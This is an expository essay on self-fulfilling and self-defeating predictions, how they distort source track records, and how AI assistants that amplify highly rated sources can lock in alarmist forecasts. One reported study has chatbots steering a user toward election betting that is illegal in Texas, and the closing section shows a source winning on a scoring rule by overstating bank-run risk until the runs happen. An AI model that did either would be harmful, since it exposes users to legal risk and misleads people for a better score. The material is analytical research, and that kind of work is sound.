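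Forecasts can also influence other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50% too, so anyone who treated the two forecasts as independent would have counted the same mistake twice.

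### Direction and evidence by type of claim

| Claim | Usual direction | Mechanism | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops will run out this week | Self-fulfilling | People buy early because they expect others to | Fair. Production in Japan was normal, but nobody varied the news at random |
| Supplies will run short next year | Self-defeating | Producers have time to make more | Weak. Mostly reasoning and examples |
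| An epidemic will kill hundreds of thousands | Self-defeating | Governments and individuals take precautions | Fairly strong that precautions work, weak on how much the projection contributed |
| A march in a long-running movement will be large | Self-defeating | People leave the marching to others | Fair. One randomised experiment, with 37 marchers |
| A single uprising against a dictator will be large | Probably self-fulfilling | A larger crowd is safer and more likely to win | Weak. Studies mix the size of the crowd with other information |
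| A candidate is almost certain to win, if voters react by staying at home | Either | The side whose supporters read the forecast more loses more votes | Good that known results cut turnout, weak that forecasts change the winner |
| A candidate is almost certain to win, if voters react by changing sides | Self-fulfilling with a bandwagon effect, self-defeating with an underdog effect | Voters join the leader or help the loser | Weak. The French estimate rests on very few elections |

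## What a fulfilled claim says about its source

A prediction that reaches enough people can come true even if its author knew nothing. Kopec gives the example of an economist whose worthless theories imply that a sound bank will soon collapse. When she publishes this prediction, it causes a run and the bank collapses. Anyone scoring her predictions would give this one the highest score. To decide whether she now deserves more trust, we need a measure of how strongly an outcome supports a hypothesis.

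The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares the probability of an outcome O if a hypothesis H is true with its probability if H is false:

likelihood ratio = Pr(O if H is true) / Pr(O if H is false)

A ratio above 1 supports H, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. You update your opinion by multiplying the odds on H by the ratio. Someone who starts at even odds and observes an outcome with a ratio of 3 should end at 3 to 1, or 75%. If the prediction was public, both probabilities in the ratio have to account for people's reactions to it.

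### Three voters and a loudspeaker

Kopec's main example is an election with three voters, A, B and C, and two candidates, X and Y. Each voter tosses a fair coin and votes for X on heads. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. Suppose she tells nobody. If A votes for X, X loses only when B and C both toss tails, so X's chance of winning is 3/4. If A votes for Y, X wins only when B and C both toss heads, so the chance is 1/4. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a victory for X is fair evidence that the analyst was right about A.

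Kopec then has her announce the prediction over a loudspeaker, and considers three ways the voters might react:

- B decides to vote for X, while A and C still toss coins. X is certain to win if A votes for X, and otherwise wins only if C tosses heads.
- A tosses first and tells the others the result. If A is voting for X, they toss coins as before. If A is voting for Y, they both vote for X.
- A tosses first and tells the others. If A is voting for X, they both join in. If A is voting for Y, they toss coins as before.

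The last column of the table gives the probability that the analyst was right about A, once we know that X won.

| Reaction | X's overall chance | X's chance if A votes for X | X's chance if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio | Analyst right about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| B and C oppose A if A chooses Y | 7/8 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
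| B and C join A if A chooses X | 5/8 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |

The announcement makes X's victory more likely in all three cases, so the prediction is always self-fulfilling. But the announcement can make the victory weaker evidence for the analyst's hypothesis, stronger evidence, or evidence against it. A scorekeeper therefore can't decide how to adjust just from knowing that a claim is reflexive, or even how large the effect is. She has to know who reacts, and whether they would react in the same way if the source were wrong.

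A failed prediction can be just as misleading. If B and C would oppose Y whenever A chose it, X can lose only if A voted for X. So if X loses, the failure of the analyst's prediction proves that her hypothesis was true.

For a strongly reflexive claim, where publication alone settles the outcome, the ratio is 1. The bank would have collapsed after the worthless economist's announcement whether her theories were good or bad, so the collapse is no evidence about them. If a scorekeeper raises her rating anyway, that is *spurious confirmation*, in which an outcome increases trust in a source more than it should. In *spurious disconfirmation*, an outcome reduces trust more than it should.

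### An argument for discounting reflexive claims

These results suggest an argument about trust ratings:

1. A trust rating should measure what a source knows.
2. A fulfilled claim is evidence of knowledge only if it was more likely to come true coming from a source that knew something than from one that didn't.
3. When a reflexive claim spreads, it is about equally likely to come true in both cases.
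4. Trust ratings should therefore ignore reflexive claims, or at least discount them.

The need for a difference in likelihood is hard to dispute, but the size of that difference depends on what the source is compared with. A source that can pick out weak banks looks impressive beside one that guesses, but ordinary beside anyone who reads banks' published accounts, since simple figures from those accounts predict failure well. A scorekeeper therefore has to choose the comparison before calculating anything. Kopec adds that his method doesn't extend to forecasts such as "a 90% chance", which need a scoring rule like the Brier score, though he expects similar problems there.

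The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that spreading a claim makes its source's knowledge irrelevant. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 strong banks and 100 weak ones, an informed source warns only about weak banks, while a guesser picks banks at random. The first two rows below use the earlier chances of failure, and the third shows a hypothetical, much worse panic.

| Exposure | Weak banks that fail | Strong banks that fail | Ratio if the named bank fails | Ratio if it survives |
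|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.1% | 10.8 | 0.52 |
| Moderate | 70% | 0.3% | 10.5 | 0.32 |
| Severe panic | 95% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.14 |

With moderate exposure, a bank's failure is almost as good evidence that the source knew something as it would be with no exposure, because a rumour of that size still rarely brings down a strong bank. In the severe panic, even a guesser's warnings come true 63% of the time, so a failure is very weak evidence. About six fulfilled warnings would provide as much evidence as one that nobody had read.

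The last column is a problem for any scheme that simply gives reflexive claims less weight. In a panic, a fulfilled warning deserves less credit, but a failed one deserves a larger penalty, because a bank that survives the panic was probably strong. Halving the weight of every reflexive claim would wrongly reduce that penalty.

### Whether being right is enough

The argument also holds only if ratings should measure knowledge, and a practical user might reject that. Suppose a newsletter has warned that 20 banks would fail, a popular assistant has repeated its warnings, and 16 of the banks have failed. The newsletter now names a bank where you keep more money than the deposit insurance covers. You should probably withdraw the money. If you leave it there and the bank fails, you could lose the uninsured part, whether the warning was based on knowledge of banks or caused the failure by frightening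 depositors.

The objection is correct for that decision. You need the probability p₁ that the bank will fail now that the warning has spread, and the newsletter's record is good evidence about it. A forecast's effect on outcomes can also be good. For example, a reassuring forecast that keeps depositors calm is both correct and useful. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of performative prediction, contrasts the "appraisal" view that such effects can be beneficial with the "mitigation" view that forecasters should model people's responses and counteract them.

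But the newsletter stays reliable only as long as it keeps its exposure. If its warnings would come true 5% of the time without the assistant and 80% with it, a change to the assistant's ranking program could suddenly turn an excellent source into a poor one. Its record is also weak evidence of how reliable it is on claims it can't influence. It was right about 16 banks, but it may not have the skill to predict next month's inflation figure.

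Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a version of this for lenders. Suppose each extra percentage point of predicted default risk adds α points to the real risk, because the borrower pays more interest. A lender fits a model to data gathered while one set of predictions was in use, then tests it while another set is in use. If the lender measures error by squaring it,

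extra error = α² × average squared difference between the two sets of predictions

If α = 0.3 and two sets of predictions differ by 20 points, the real risk shifts by 6 points, which adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to the average squared error. This extra error disappears only if predictions have no effect or the two sets are identical. A newsletter's record is limited in the same way because it covers banks whose depositors had read the newsletter.

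Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, concludes that fragility matters methodologically, rather than reflexivity as such. A relation is fragile when it is hard to predict because it holds only intermittently or briefly. This is a fair correction to the reply. If the newsletter's exposure never changed, its effect on banks might be as dependable as any other regularity, while a source that understood banks perfectly could make wrong predictions because of a new law. A reflexive record is a poor guide when exposure is likely to change, as it is when exposure depends on a company's software.

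A second difficulty arises when users' own decisions affect the outcome. A hospital's decisions affect how long its patients live, whereas one depositor can treat a bank's fate as settled. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit.

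An invented example shows how this affects the model's record. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everybody is treated, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 of the fast-growing group do. A common test of such models pairs a random patient who survived with a random patient who died, and measures how often the model gave the survivor the better chance, counting ties as half. The model's score rises from 60% to 71%, although 20 more patients die within six months.

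A calibration test would have revealed the problem here, because the model gave the second group a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has changed nothing, so it was useless for deciding whom to treat.

### Reflexivity as a statistical bias

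Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, accepts that reflexive predictions can change what an observation is evidence for, but considers this a technical problem. He treats reflexivity as an ordinary statistical bias that standard econometric methods can in principle remove.

Kopec's election example partly supports his view. Anyone who knows how the three voters react can calculate the correct ratio and will not be misled. But removing a bias does not recover lost information. If the correct ratio is 1, even a perfect analysis cannot make the outcome evidence about the source, and the scorekeeper will need other evidence.

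The correction also needs data that scorekeepers rarely have. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the records must include the prediction as well as each case's features and outcome, and even then the prediction's effect on the outcome may be impossible to work out. For example, a newsletter might warn about every bank whose losses exceed 10% of its assets, and about no others. If 70% of the named banks fail, the losses might explain all of the failures, or the warnings might explain many of them. Scorekeepers couldn't tell which, because there would be no banks with losses that large and no warning to compare with the named ones.

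They identify three situations in which the effect can be separated:

- The predictions are partly random. If the newsletter tosses coins to leave out some weak banks, the omitted banks show what happens without a warning.
- The predictions come in steps. Banks with losses of 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical, but only the second gets a warning, so a jump in failures between them is probably due to the warning.
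- The predictions vary with the cases' features in a more complicated way than the outcomes would by themselves. The extra variation then does some of the work of a coin toss.

Random omission gives the clearest answer, but it takes many cases. Suppose the newsletter names 80 of 100 weak banks, chosen at random. If 56 of those 80 fail and 10 of the other 20 do, the failure rates are 70% and 50%, which suggests that being named raises the failure rate by 20 percentage points. The standard error is about 12 points, though, so the result is compatible with no effect. With ten times as many banks, the standard error would fall to about 4 points, but no country could supply 1,000 weak banks for such a test.

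These methods also assume that a prediction about one case does not affect the others. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave spill-overs between cases to future work, but such effects are likely in a banking scare, where a warning about one bank can start a run on another. *Reflexive Measurement* (2022) discusses the related problem of measurements that change what they measure, and argues that social science needs a model of this effect. For a track record, that would mean knowing who saw each claim as well as what it predicted.

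One experiment completely separated the influence of predictions from knowledge of the outcome, because the researchers had invented the predictions themselves. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes how, in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. They had actually picked these pupils, about 20% of the school, at random, so the predictions contained no information about who would improve. Eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained significantly more in IQ than the others, though later researchers have warned against overstating the size of the effect.

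### Mistakes that produce no warning

Without an experiment, people usually notice a bad source because its claims fail. King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling predictions remove this check, so mistakes produce no "error signals". Their example is a city whose police use software to predict which areas will have the most crime. A bug makes the predictions random, but nobody knows. Captain Deployment sends extra patrols to the predicted areas. Captain Rotation keeps patrols at their usual strength and only changes which officers go where. Captain Avoidance sends her officers to other areas to reduce their stress.

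Suppose an ordinary area has 10 recorded crimes a month, extra patrols add four to the record, and withdrawing patrols removes four. One captain sends extra patrols to the areas where the software predicts more crime. After a month, he finds 14 crimes in each, compared with 10 in other areas, and concludes that the software works. A second captain patrols all areas equally, finds 10 crimes in each, and begins to doubt the software. A third withdraws patrols from the predicted areas, finds six crimes in each, and also concludes that something is wrong. The amount of crime may be the same in all three districts, but the software predicts recorded crime, which depends on how many officers are there to record it.

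King and Mertens concede that Captain Deployment could have seen this coming. They worry about systems that nobody understands well, where checking predictions against outcomes may be the best quality control available. A conscientious captain who makes this check every month will become more confident in random numbers. Comparing the three captains' figures would expose the fault, because recorded crime follows the patrols and is unrelated to the predictions. But somebody would have to see all three sets of figures, and organisations often keep the people who make predictions apart from the people who use them.

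This separation also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. When asked why recorded crime rose in a neighbourhood, the software's developers can sincerely say that they only made a prediction, and the captain can sincerely say that she only relied on it. After a bank run, a newsletter's owner and the company whose assistant repeated his claim could give the same two answers, and the newsletter's excellent record would seem to support both.

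King and Mertens' medical example shows that this can happen even when nobody overlooks the prediction's effect. Doctors test a patient in a coma and predict a poor outcome, so they withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The decision may be right. But if they do this after every bad test result, every death will match the prediction, and no patient can recover to show that the test was wrong. In Kopec's terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even 50 such deaths give the doctors no reason to grow more confident in the test.

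### The accurate warning that looks like a false alarm

King and Mertens treat self-defeating predictions as less dangerous, because a failed prediction at least prompts people to look for a mistake. But sometimes there is no mistake. Suppose the police software worked, and that under normal patrols each predicted area would have had 12 recorded crimes. Captain Avoidance would have found eight in each, compared with 10 elsewhere, and might have cancelled a good system.

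Van Amsterdam and colleagues find the same problem in medicine. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors give the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 10%. Both groups now have the same risk, so the model's groupings no longer help predict who will have a heart attack. Its score on the test of survivors and deaths, applied here to heart attacks, falls from 66% to 50%, no better than guessing. A hospital that judged the model by this score would withdraw it and lose the benefit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly argue that if a system for warning schools which pupils may drop out is effective, its warnings should make dropping out less likely.

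The error can be very large for a source that warns about banks. Suppose an informed source names 20 weak banks, and a regulator inspects each one and provides enough capital to cut its risk of failure from 50% to 5%. One bank fails and 19 survive. A scorekeeper starts at even odds and treats the banks as independent. If she ignores the rescues and multiplies the ratios for unread warnings, she will conclude that the odds are about 20,000 to 1 that the source was guessing. If she allows for the rescues, she will conclude from the same outcomes that the odds are about 4 to 1 that it was informed. The inspection reports are better evidence than either calculation, because the regulator found heavy losses at all 20 banks, and a guesser would have named only about two banks with such losses.

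## How a model's amplification turns reach into reputation

A mistaken rating does little harm unless someone acts on it. An assistant that trusts sources with good track records acts on ratings by repeating those sources more, which gives them more exposure. That exposure changes the chance that a source's reflexive claims come true, and the outcomes change its rating. A source can therefore earn a good reputation partly because it already has a large audience.

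### An alarmist and a sober source

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the loop. Every month two newsletters forecast whether each of 100 banks will fail, with a new set of banks each time. The alarmist always says 80% and the sober newsletter always says 20%. An assistant gives the alarmist a share e of the exposure and the sober newsletter the rest. Depositors react to what they read, so each bank's real risk of failure is

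q = 0.2 + 0.6e

When a bank fails, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.04 and the sober newsletter's is 0.64, where lower is better. When a bank survives, the scores are the other way round. The expected scores are therefore

alarmist: 0.04q + 0.64(1 − q) = 0.52 − 0.36e

sober newsletter: 0.64q + 0.04(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.36e

| Alarmist's share of exposure | Risk of failure | Alarmist's score | Sober newsletter's score |
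|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Neither newsletter changes its forecast or has any new information about banks, yet their scores swap when the exposure moves from one to the other.

Suppose the assistant updates the alarmist's share of the exposure, e, every month by adding the alarmist's lead, which is the sober newsletter's score minus the alarmist's. The lead is 0.72(e − 0.5), so each update multiplies the share's distance from 50% by 1.72. If the alarmist starts with 55% of the exposure, its share rises to 58.6%, 64.8%, 75.4%, 93.8% and then 100%. If it starts with 45%, its share falls to zero just as fast. The tipping point is 50%, and above it the alarmist *locks in*, meaning that its exposure produces the outcomes that justify its exposure. Starting at 55%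 leads to about 80 failures a month, while starting at 45% leads to about 20.

Luck can push the alarmist newsletter past the tipping point. Suppose it has 40% of the exposure, so that each bank's risk is 44%, and the assistant then gives all the exposure to whichever newsletter scores better on a sample of ten banks. The alarmist wins if at least six of them fail, which has about a 24% chance of happening. Each bank's risk is then 80%, and the sober newsletter regains the exposure only if at least six banks in a sample of ten survive, which would happen about once every 13 years.

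A more skilful rival wouldn't end the lock-in either. Once the risk of failure is 80%, no forecaster who gives every bank the same probability can expect a better Brier score than the alarmist's 0.16. The rival could only show that the banks would have been safer if people had read something else, which the score doesn't measure.

The model assumes that depositors react very strongly. With the Brier score, the higher of two forecasts does better only if the real risk is above the midpoint between them, which here is 50%. If full exposure for the alarmist raised the risk only to 40%, the sober newsletter would always score better and lock-in would be impossible. A much smaller rise in the real risk can reverse the order of two sources that nearly agree. If one forecasts 2% and the other 4%, a rise from 2% to 5% is enough. But their expected scores would then differ by less than 0.001, so for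 years the ranking would depend mostly on luck.

### A warner who is right until people listen

The opposite happens if people respond to a warning by preventing what it predicts. Suppose the newsletter that says 80% is now a warner whose readers include regulators, and the more exposure it gets, the more banks they rescue in time:

q = 0.8 − 0.6e

The other newsletter is complacent and still says 20%. The warner is right about the unexposed outcome, since 80 of the 100 banks would fail without its warnings. But as more people hear those warnings, the warner's expected score, now 0.16 + 0.36e, gets worse, while the complacent newsletter's, 0.52 − 0.36e, improves.

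Under the same monthly rule, a warner that starts with 10% of the exposure rises to 38.8%, 46.9% and 49.1% over the next three months and settles at 50%, where both newsletters score 0.34. The better source never keeps a lead, because getting ahead brings it more exposure, which makes its forecasts less accurate.

If the assistant reacts more strongly to scores, the exposure overshoots. Adding two and a half times the lead would take the warner's exposure from 10% to 82%, then to 24%, 70% and 34%. An assistant that gave all the exposure to last month's winner would keep switching between the two newsletters, with about 20 failures one month and 80 the next.

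In either case about half the banks fail on average, compared with 20 in 100 if the assistant always repeated the warner. Following the scores therefore leads to about 30 more bank failures a month. If the assistant always repeated the warner, the complacent newsletter would have a much better record than the warner, but only because the warnings it disputed had prevented failures.

### What a model adds to ordinary media

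Newspapers and television had such loops long before AI. A commentator who predicts one crash correctly gets invited back, and her next warning reaches more people. But each newspaper reaches only some readers, and its editors choose their own sources. If ten editors each tossed a coin to choose between quoting the alarmist newsletter and the sober one, the chance that all ten would pick the same one is about 0.2%. A single assistant that repeats only its top-rated source always gives one newsletter the assistant's whole audience.

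Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Morgenstern had already distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones in 1928. Their own example is a traffic service used by millions of drivers, whose predictions move less traffic once a competitor takes some of its users. With Meena Jagadeesan, they proposed a measure of this influence in 2022, which they call *performative power*. For each change a company could make to its system, take the expected difference between what happens to each person now and what would happen after the change, and average it over everyone. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages:

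performative power = largest, over possible changes, of the average expected effect per person

The same definition applies to banks. Suppose the assistant in the first example starts by giving the alarmist no exposure. It could then raise each bank's risk by up to 60 percentage points by giving the alarmist more exposure, so its performative power over that risk is 0.6.

In their theoretical model of competing firms, a monopoly has the most performative power, and the ability to personalise predictions increases it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, much as two shops selling identical goods are enough to keep prices down. This last result is about firms that compete for the people they influence, so it offers little reassurance about assistants that cite the same newsletter. Two such assistants may have half the users each, but together they frighten as many depositors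 as a single assistant with all the users would.

The length of the period a rating covers also matters. Suppose the sober newsletter has had all the exposure for years, and then a scare gives the alarmist all of it for three months. A rating that covers the last five years will hardly change, and the sober newsletter will get its exposure back. A rating that covers less than six months will put the alarmist ahead, because the scare takes up most of that period.

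AI agents can already use ratings whose influence fades much faster. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where an agent can look up the reputation of a website, a tool or another agent before using it, and leave a rating afterwards. Each rating's weight halves every three days, so if ratings arrive at a steady rate, those from the last three days count as much as all the earlier ones together. That is sensible for software tools, which can break overnight, but for forecasts of bank failures, ratings from a four-day scare could outweigh those earned over years of good judgement.

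Chard and colleagues also simulated what happens when ratings determine who gets consulted. Some of the simulated agents always gave wrong answers, and the researchers scored how well the ratings identified them, with 1 for perfect detection. The score was 1.00 when agents chose each other at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to ratings. It fell to 0.07 when they consulted only agents above a minimum rating and level of confidence, because low-rated agents then received no requests and nobody collected more evidence about them. Agents that began well and then turned bad went through a cycle similar to the warner's. Their ratings fell, they stopped receiving requests, the evidence faded, and other agents consulted them again and caught them again.

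Exposure didn't affect whether the simulated agents' answers were correct, so this is a different problem from lock-in. Lock-in is also easier to avoid with public forecasts, since one can score a newsletter even if nobody reads it. But if everyone is reading the alarmist, their reactions can still affect the outcomes used to score that newsletter.

### How much ranking changes what people read

Researchers have measured parts of the loop separately. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much a search engine can redirect attention by reordering its results. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide elements such as advertisements and shopping boxes. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too quickly for anyone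 to notice. Over five months the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

Moving the top Google result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average, so an engineer who treated clicks as evidence of quality would find support for almost any order she had chosen. Clicks still contained some information about quality, because Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than its usual second or third result did when moved there.

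The researchers contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not represent all users. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the European Commission found a similar effect from a two-place move in Britain. The experiment is strong evidence that ranking changes what people open, but it did not measure whether they believed or acted on what they read.

Clicks are a poorer measure of exposure when people read AI answers. According to Pew Research Center figures cited in *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people who saw a Google AI summary clicked on one of its cited sources in only 1% of visits. At that rate, a newsletter's claim could reach a million people through such summaries while the newsletter gained perhaps 10,000 readers.

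### Which sources assistants cite

Huang and colleagues put 11,000 real search queries to several systems to find out which sources get this exposure. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, cited a median of three sources when it searched the web, and cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries. Its 100 most-cited sites overlapped by about a quarter with those in Google's ordinary results. Social media made up 0.1% of its citations, compared with 13.4% of Google's results, so a rumour on WhatsApp or Facebook would have had little chance of appearing in its answers until a news site reported it.

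The systems also differed in how cautiously they wrote. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without a web search, 1.5% with one, and 1.0% of Google's summaries. If an assistant drops such words from a claim that a bank "may" fail, the claim becomes more alarming and easier to mark as true or false. But Huang and colleagues only compared the systems' answers with each other, and didn't count how many cautious words each system removed from its sources. They conclude that web search preserves the language of confidence, but in their data words of certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0% without a search to 0.7% with one and 0.5% in Google's summaries.

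Other studies differ on how many sources an assistant uses. ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), 3.4 sources in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), and 14.7 in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). The questions, settings and ChatGPT version all affect these counts, so none of them applies to ChatGPT in general.

The citations are also spread unevenly across websites. *Synthetic Sources?* measures this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every website gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of them. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated, at 0.65, and Microsoft Copilot's the least, at 0.49. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the websites of the providers the questions were about, compared with 17% of Gemini's. If ChatGPT treated questions about banks the same way, it would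 often quote the bank's own reassurances, while Gemini would rely more on what others wrote about the bank.

*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* reports that official, news and specialist sites received 79% to 88% of citations, and takes this as a sign that a source's identity strongly affects whether an assistant cites it. That is plausible, but these sites also publish a large share of the relevant pages, so an assistant that ignored reputation might cite them nearly as often. Researchers would have to show an assistant the same text under different publishers' names to separate the two explanations.

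These studies also don't show that assistants reward sources for being right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots about the news and told them to cite their sources, which they did in 85% to 98% of answers. The chatbots that cited sources more often were not significantly more accurate, but with only six chatbots, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

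None of these studies follows a source through the whole loop, from its rating to its exposure, to the outcome, and back to its rating. The search experiment follows it only as far as clicks, and the citation studies only as far as the answer. Cookson and colleagues linked exposure on Twitter to later falls in bank shares, which covers the step from exposure to outcome, but they did not rate the people who tweeted. To measure the whole loop, a company would have to randomly vary how often its assistant repeated certain sources, then track both the outcomes and the sources' ratings. It would have to vary this between towns or countries rather than between individual users, because two users may have accounts at the same bank.

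### Betting odds in chatbot answers

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are an obvious choice for an assistant that trusts good track records, because their odds are explicit probabilities and every bet eventually resolves. In July 2026, ChatGPT started displaying World Cup odds from Kalshi, an American betting exchange (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). The odds were labeled with Kalshi's name, but ChatGPT didn't link to the exchange or let users place bets.

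Election odds repeated by a chatbot may affect the result because voters may respond to them. Match odds carry little of this risk, since players are unlikely to perform worse because ChatGPT gives their team a 30% chance. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) tested five chatbots ten times each, posing as someone in Austin who wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race and asking for the current odds and where to place the bet. In 48 of the 50 tests, the chatbot directed them to a prediction market, although election betting is illegal in Texas and every chatbot mentioned the ban when asked about it directly. They report that several providers have built live market data into their systems, and that Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket have announced partnerships with Google, Perplexity and Grok.

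The researchers asked for odds, so the test doesn't show how often chatbots give them to people who only ask about the candidates. It also doesn't show any effect on voting. But if millions of voters saw the same odds, an assistant could influence turnout and then credit the market with predicting the result. Traders could also move the odds deliberately.

### Retraining on the results

A company that retrains its ranking program on recent clicks or outcomes repeats the loop automatically. The new program learns from data that the old one helped to produce, including data shaped by the old program's mistakes.

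*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how such mistakes accumulate. One of its tests uses a router, a program that chooses which language-model responses to collect and then learns from them. An error in one round changes the data for the next, so the total error comes from both the latest sample and everything before it. The usual confidence intervals allow only for the latest sample. Gao and colleagues found that, much more often than they should, these intervals missed the value that retraining was approaching. An engineer who used them to rate news sources would be too sure of her ratings, even after many rounds.

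A more hopeful result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that an outcome depends partly on something the model can't influence, which he calls a *stable signal*, and partly on the model's own prediction. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to the ones with high predictions. The same equation works for an assistant that predicts how many minutes people will spend reading a newsletter:

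reading time = quality + β × predicted reading time

Here β measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose β is 1.5. A poor newsletter has a quality of 1 and a good one has a quality of 2, but the assistant starts by predicting a reading time of 4 minutes for the poor one and 1 minute for the good one. If it uses the latest reading times as its next predictions, both predictions grow without limit, and the poor newsletter's stays higher. Hardt's remedy is to penalise large predictions during training. With a penalty of δ, each new prediction is the latest reading time divided by 1 + δ.

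| Rounds of retraining | Poor, no penalty | Good, no penalty | Poor, δ = 1 | Good, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 7.25 | 3.13 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 18.25 | 12.88 | 2.84 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 28.38 | 21.31 | 2.63 | 3.05 |

With the penalty, the good newsletter overtakes the poor one in the fourth round, and the predictions approach 4 minutes for the good one and 2 for the poor one, in proportion to their quality. Hardt proves that, however strong the feedback is, a large enough penalty works as long as there is some stable signal to find. In his model, lock-in therefore results from how the company retrains, and the company can avoid it.

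The two bank newsletters behave similarly. Suppose the alarmist newsletter would get 20% of the exposure if the assistant ignored scores, and each month the assistant adds half of the alarmist's lead in score to that baseline. Even if a scare gives the alarmist all the exposure, its lead is only 0.36, so its share drops to 38% the next month. That is below the tipping point, so the sober newsletter scores better and the alarmist's share keeps falling, to about 3%. If the assistant added four times the lead instead, the alarmist would keep all the exposure.

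Both examples assume that exposure has the same effect on every source's results, which is doubtful for reflexive claims. An alarming claim about a bank can move depositors in a way that a sober one can't. Hardt extends his equation to this case, and predictions then settle at

quality / (1 + δ − β)

with a different β for each source. Suppose the poor newsletter is sensational, with a β of 1.8, while the good one has a β of 0.5. With the same penalty of 1, the predictions settle at 5 minutes for the poor newsletter and about 1.3 for the good one. Retraining has converged, and it no longer matters which newsletter started ahead, but the assistant still ranks the poor one first because its readers react more strongly to being shown it.

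## What a source gains by moving its own outcomes

In the examples so far, a source's exposure changed while its forecasts stayed the same. A source that knows how its readers react can also choose the forecast that will score best, which is usually not a correct one. Proper scoring rules assume that forecasts can't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, but most later work on scoring rules has left it unstated.

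### Making the outcome easier to predict

If a source announces probability p and the real probability then becomes f(p), its expected Brier score has two parts:

expected Brier score = f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

The first part of the score measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is largest when the real chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The second part is the squared difference between the forecast and the real chance. A weather forecaster can reduce only the second part, because she can't change the chance of rain. A source whose readers react to its forecasts can also lower its score by making the outcome more certain.

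Oesterheld and colleagues use an equivalent measure, the quadratic score, for which higher is better:

expected quadratic score = 2p·f(p) − ‖p‖²

The list p gives the announced probability of each outcome, such as "run" and "no run", and f(p) gives the real probabilities. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared entries of p. With two outcomes, the quadratic score equals 1 minus twice the Brier score. The table applies the quadratic score to the bank-run function, for which 10%, 60% and 90% are correct forecasts.

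| Announced risk of a run | Real risk | Expected Brier score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.892 |

The source that says a run is certain has the best record. It overstates the risk by 5.4 percentage points, but it frightens so many depositors that the outcome is easy to predict. If it covers 100 such banks, about 95 have runs, compared with about 10 if it honestly announces a 10% risk.

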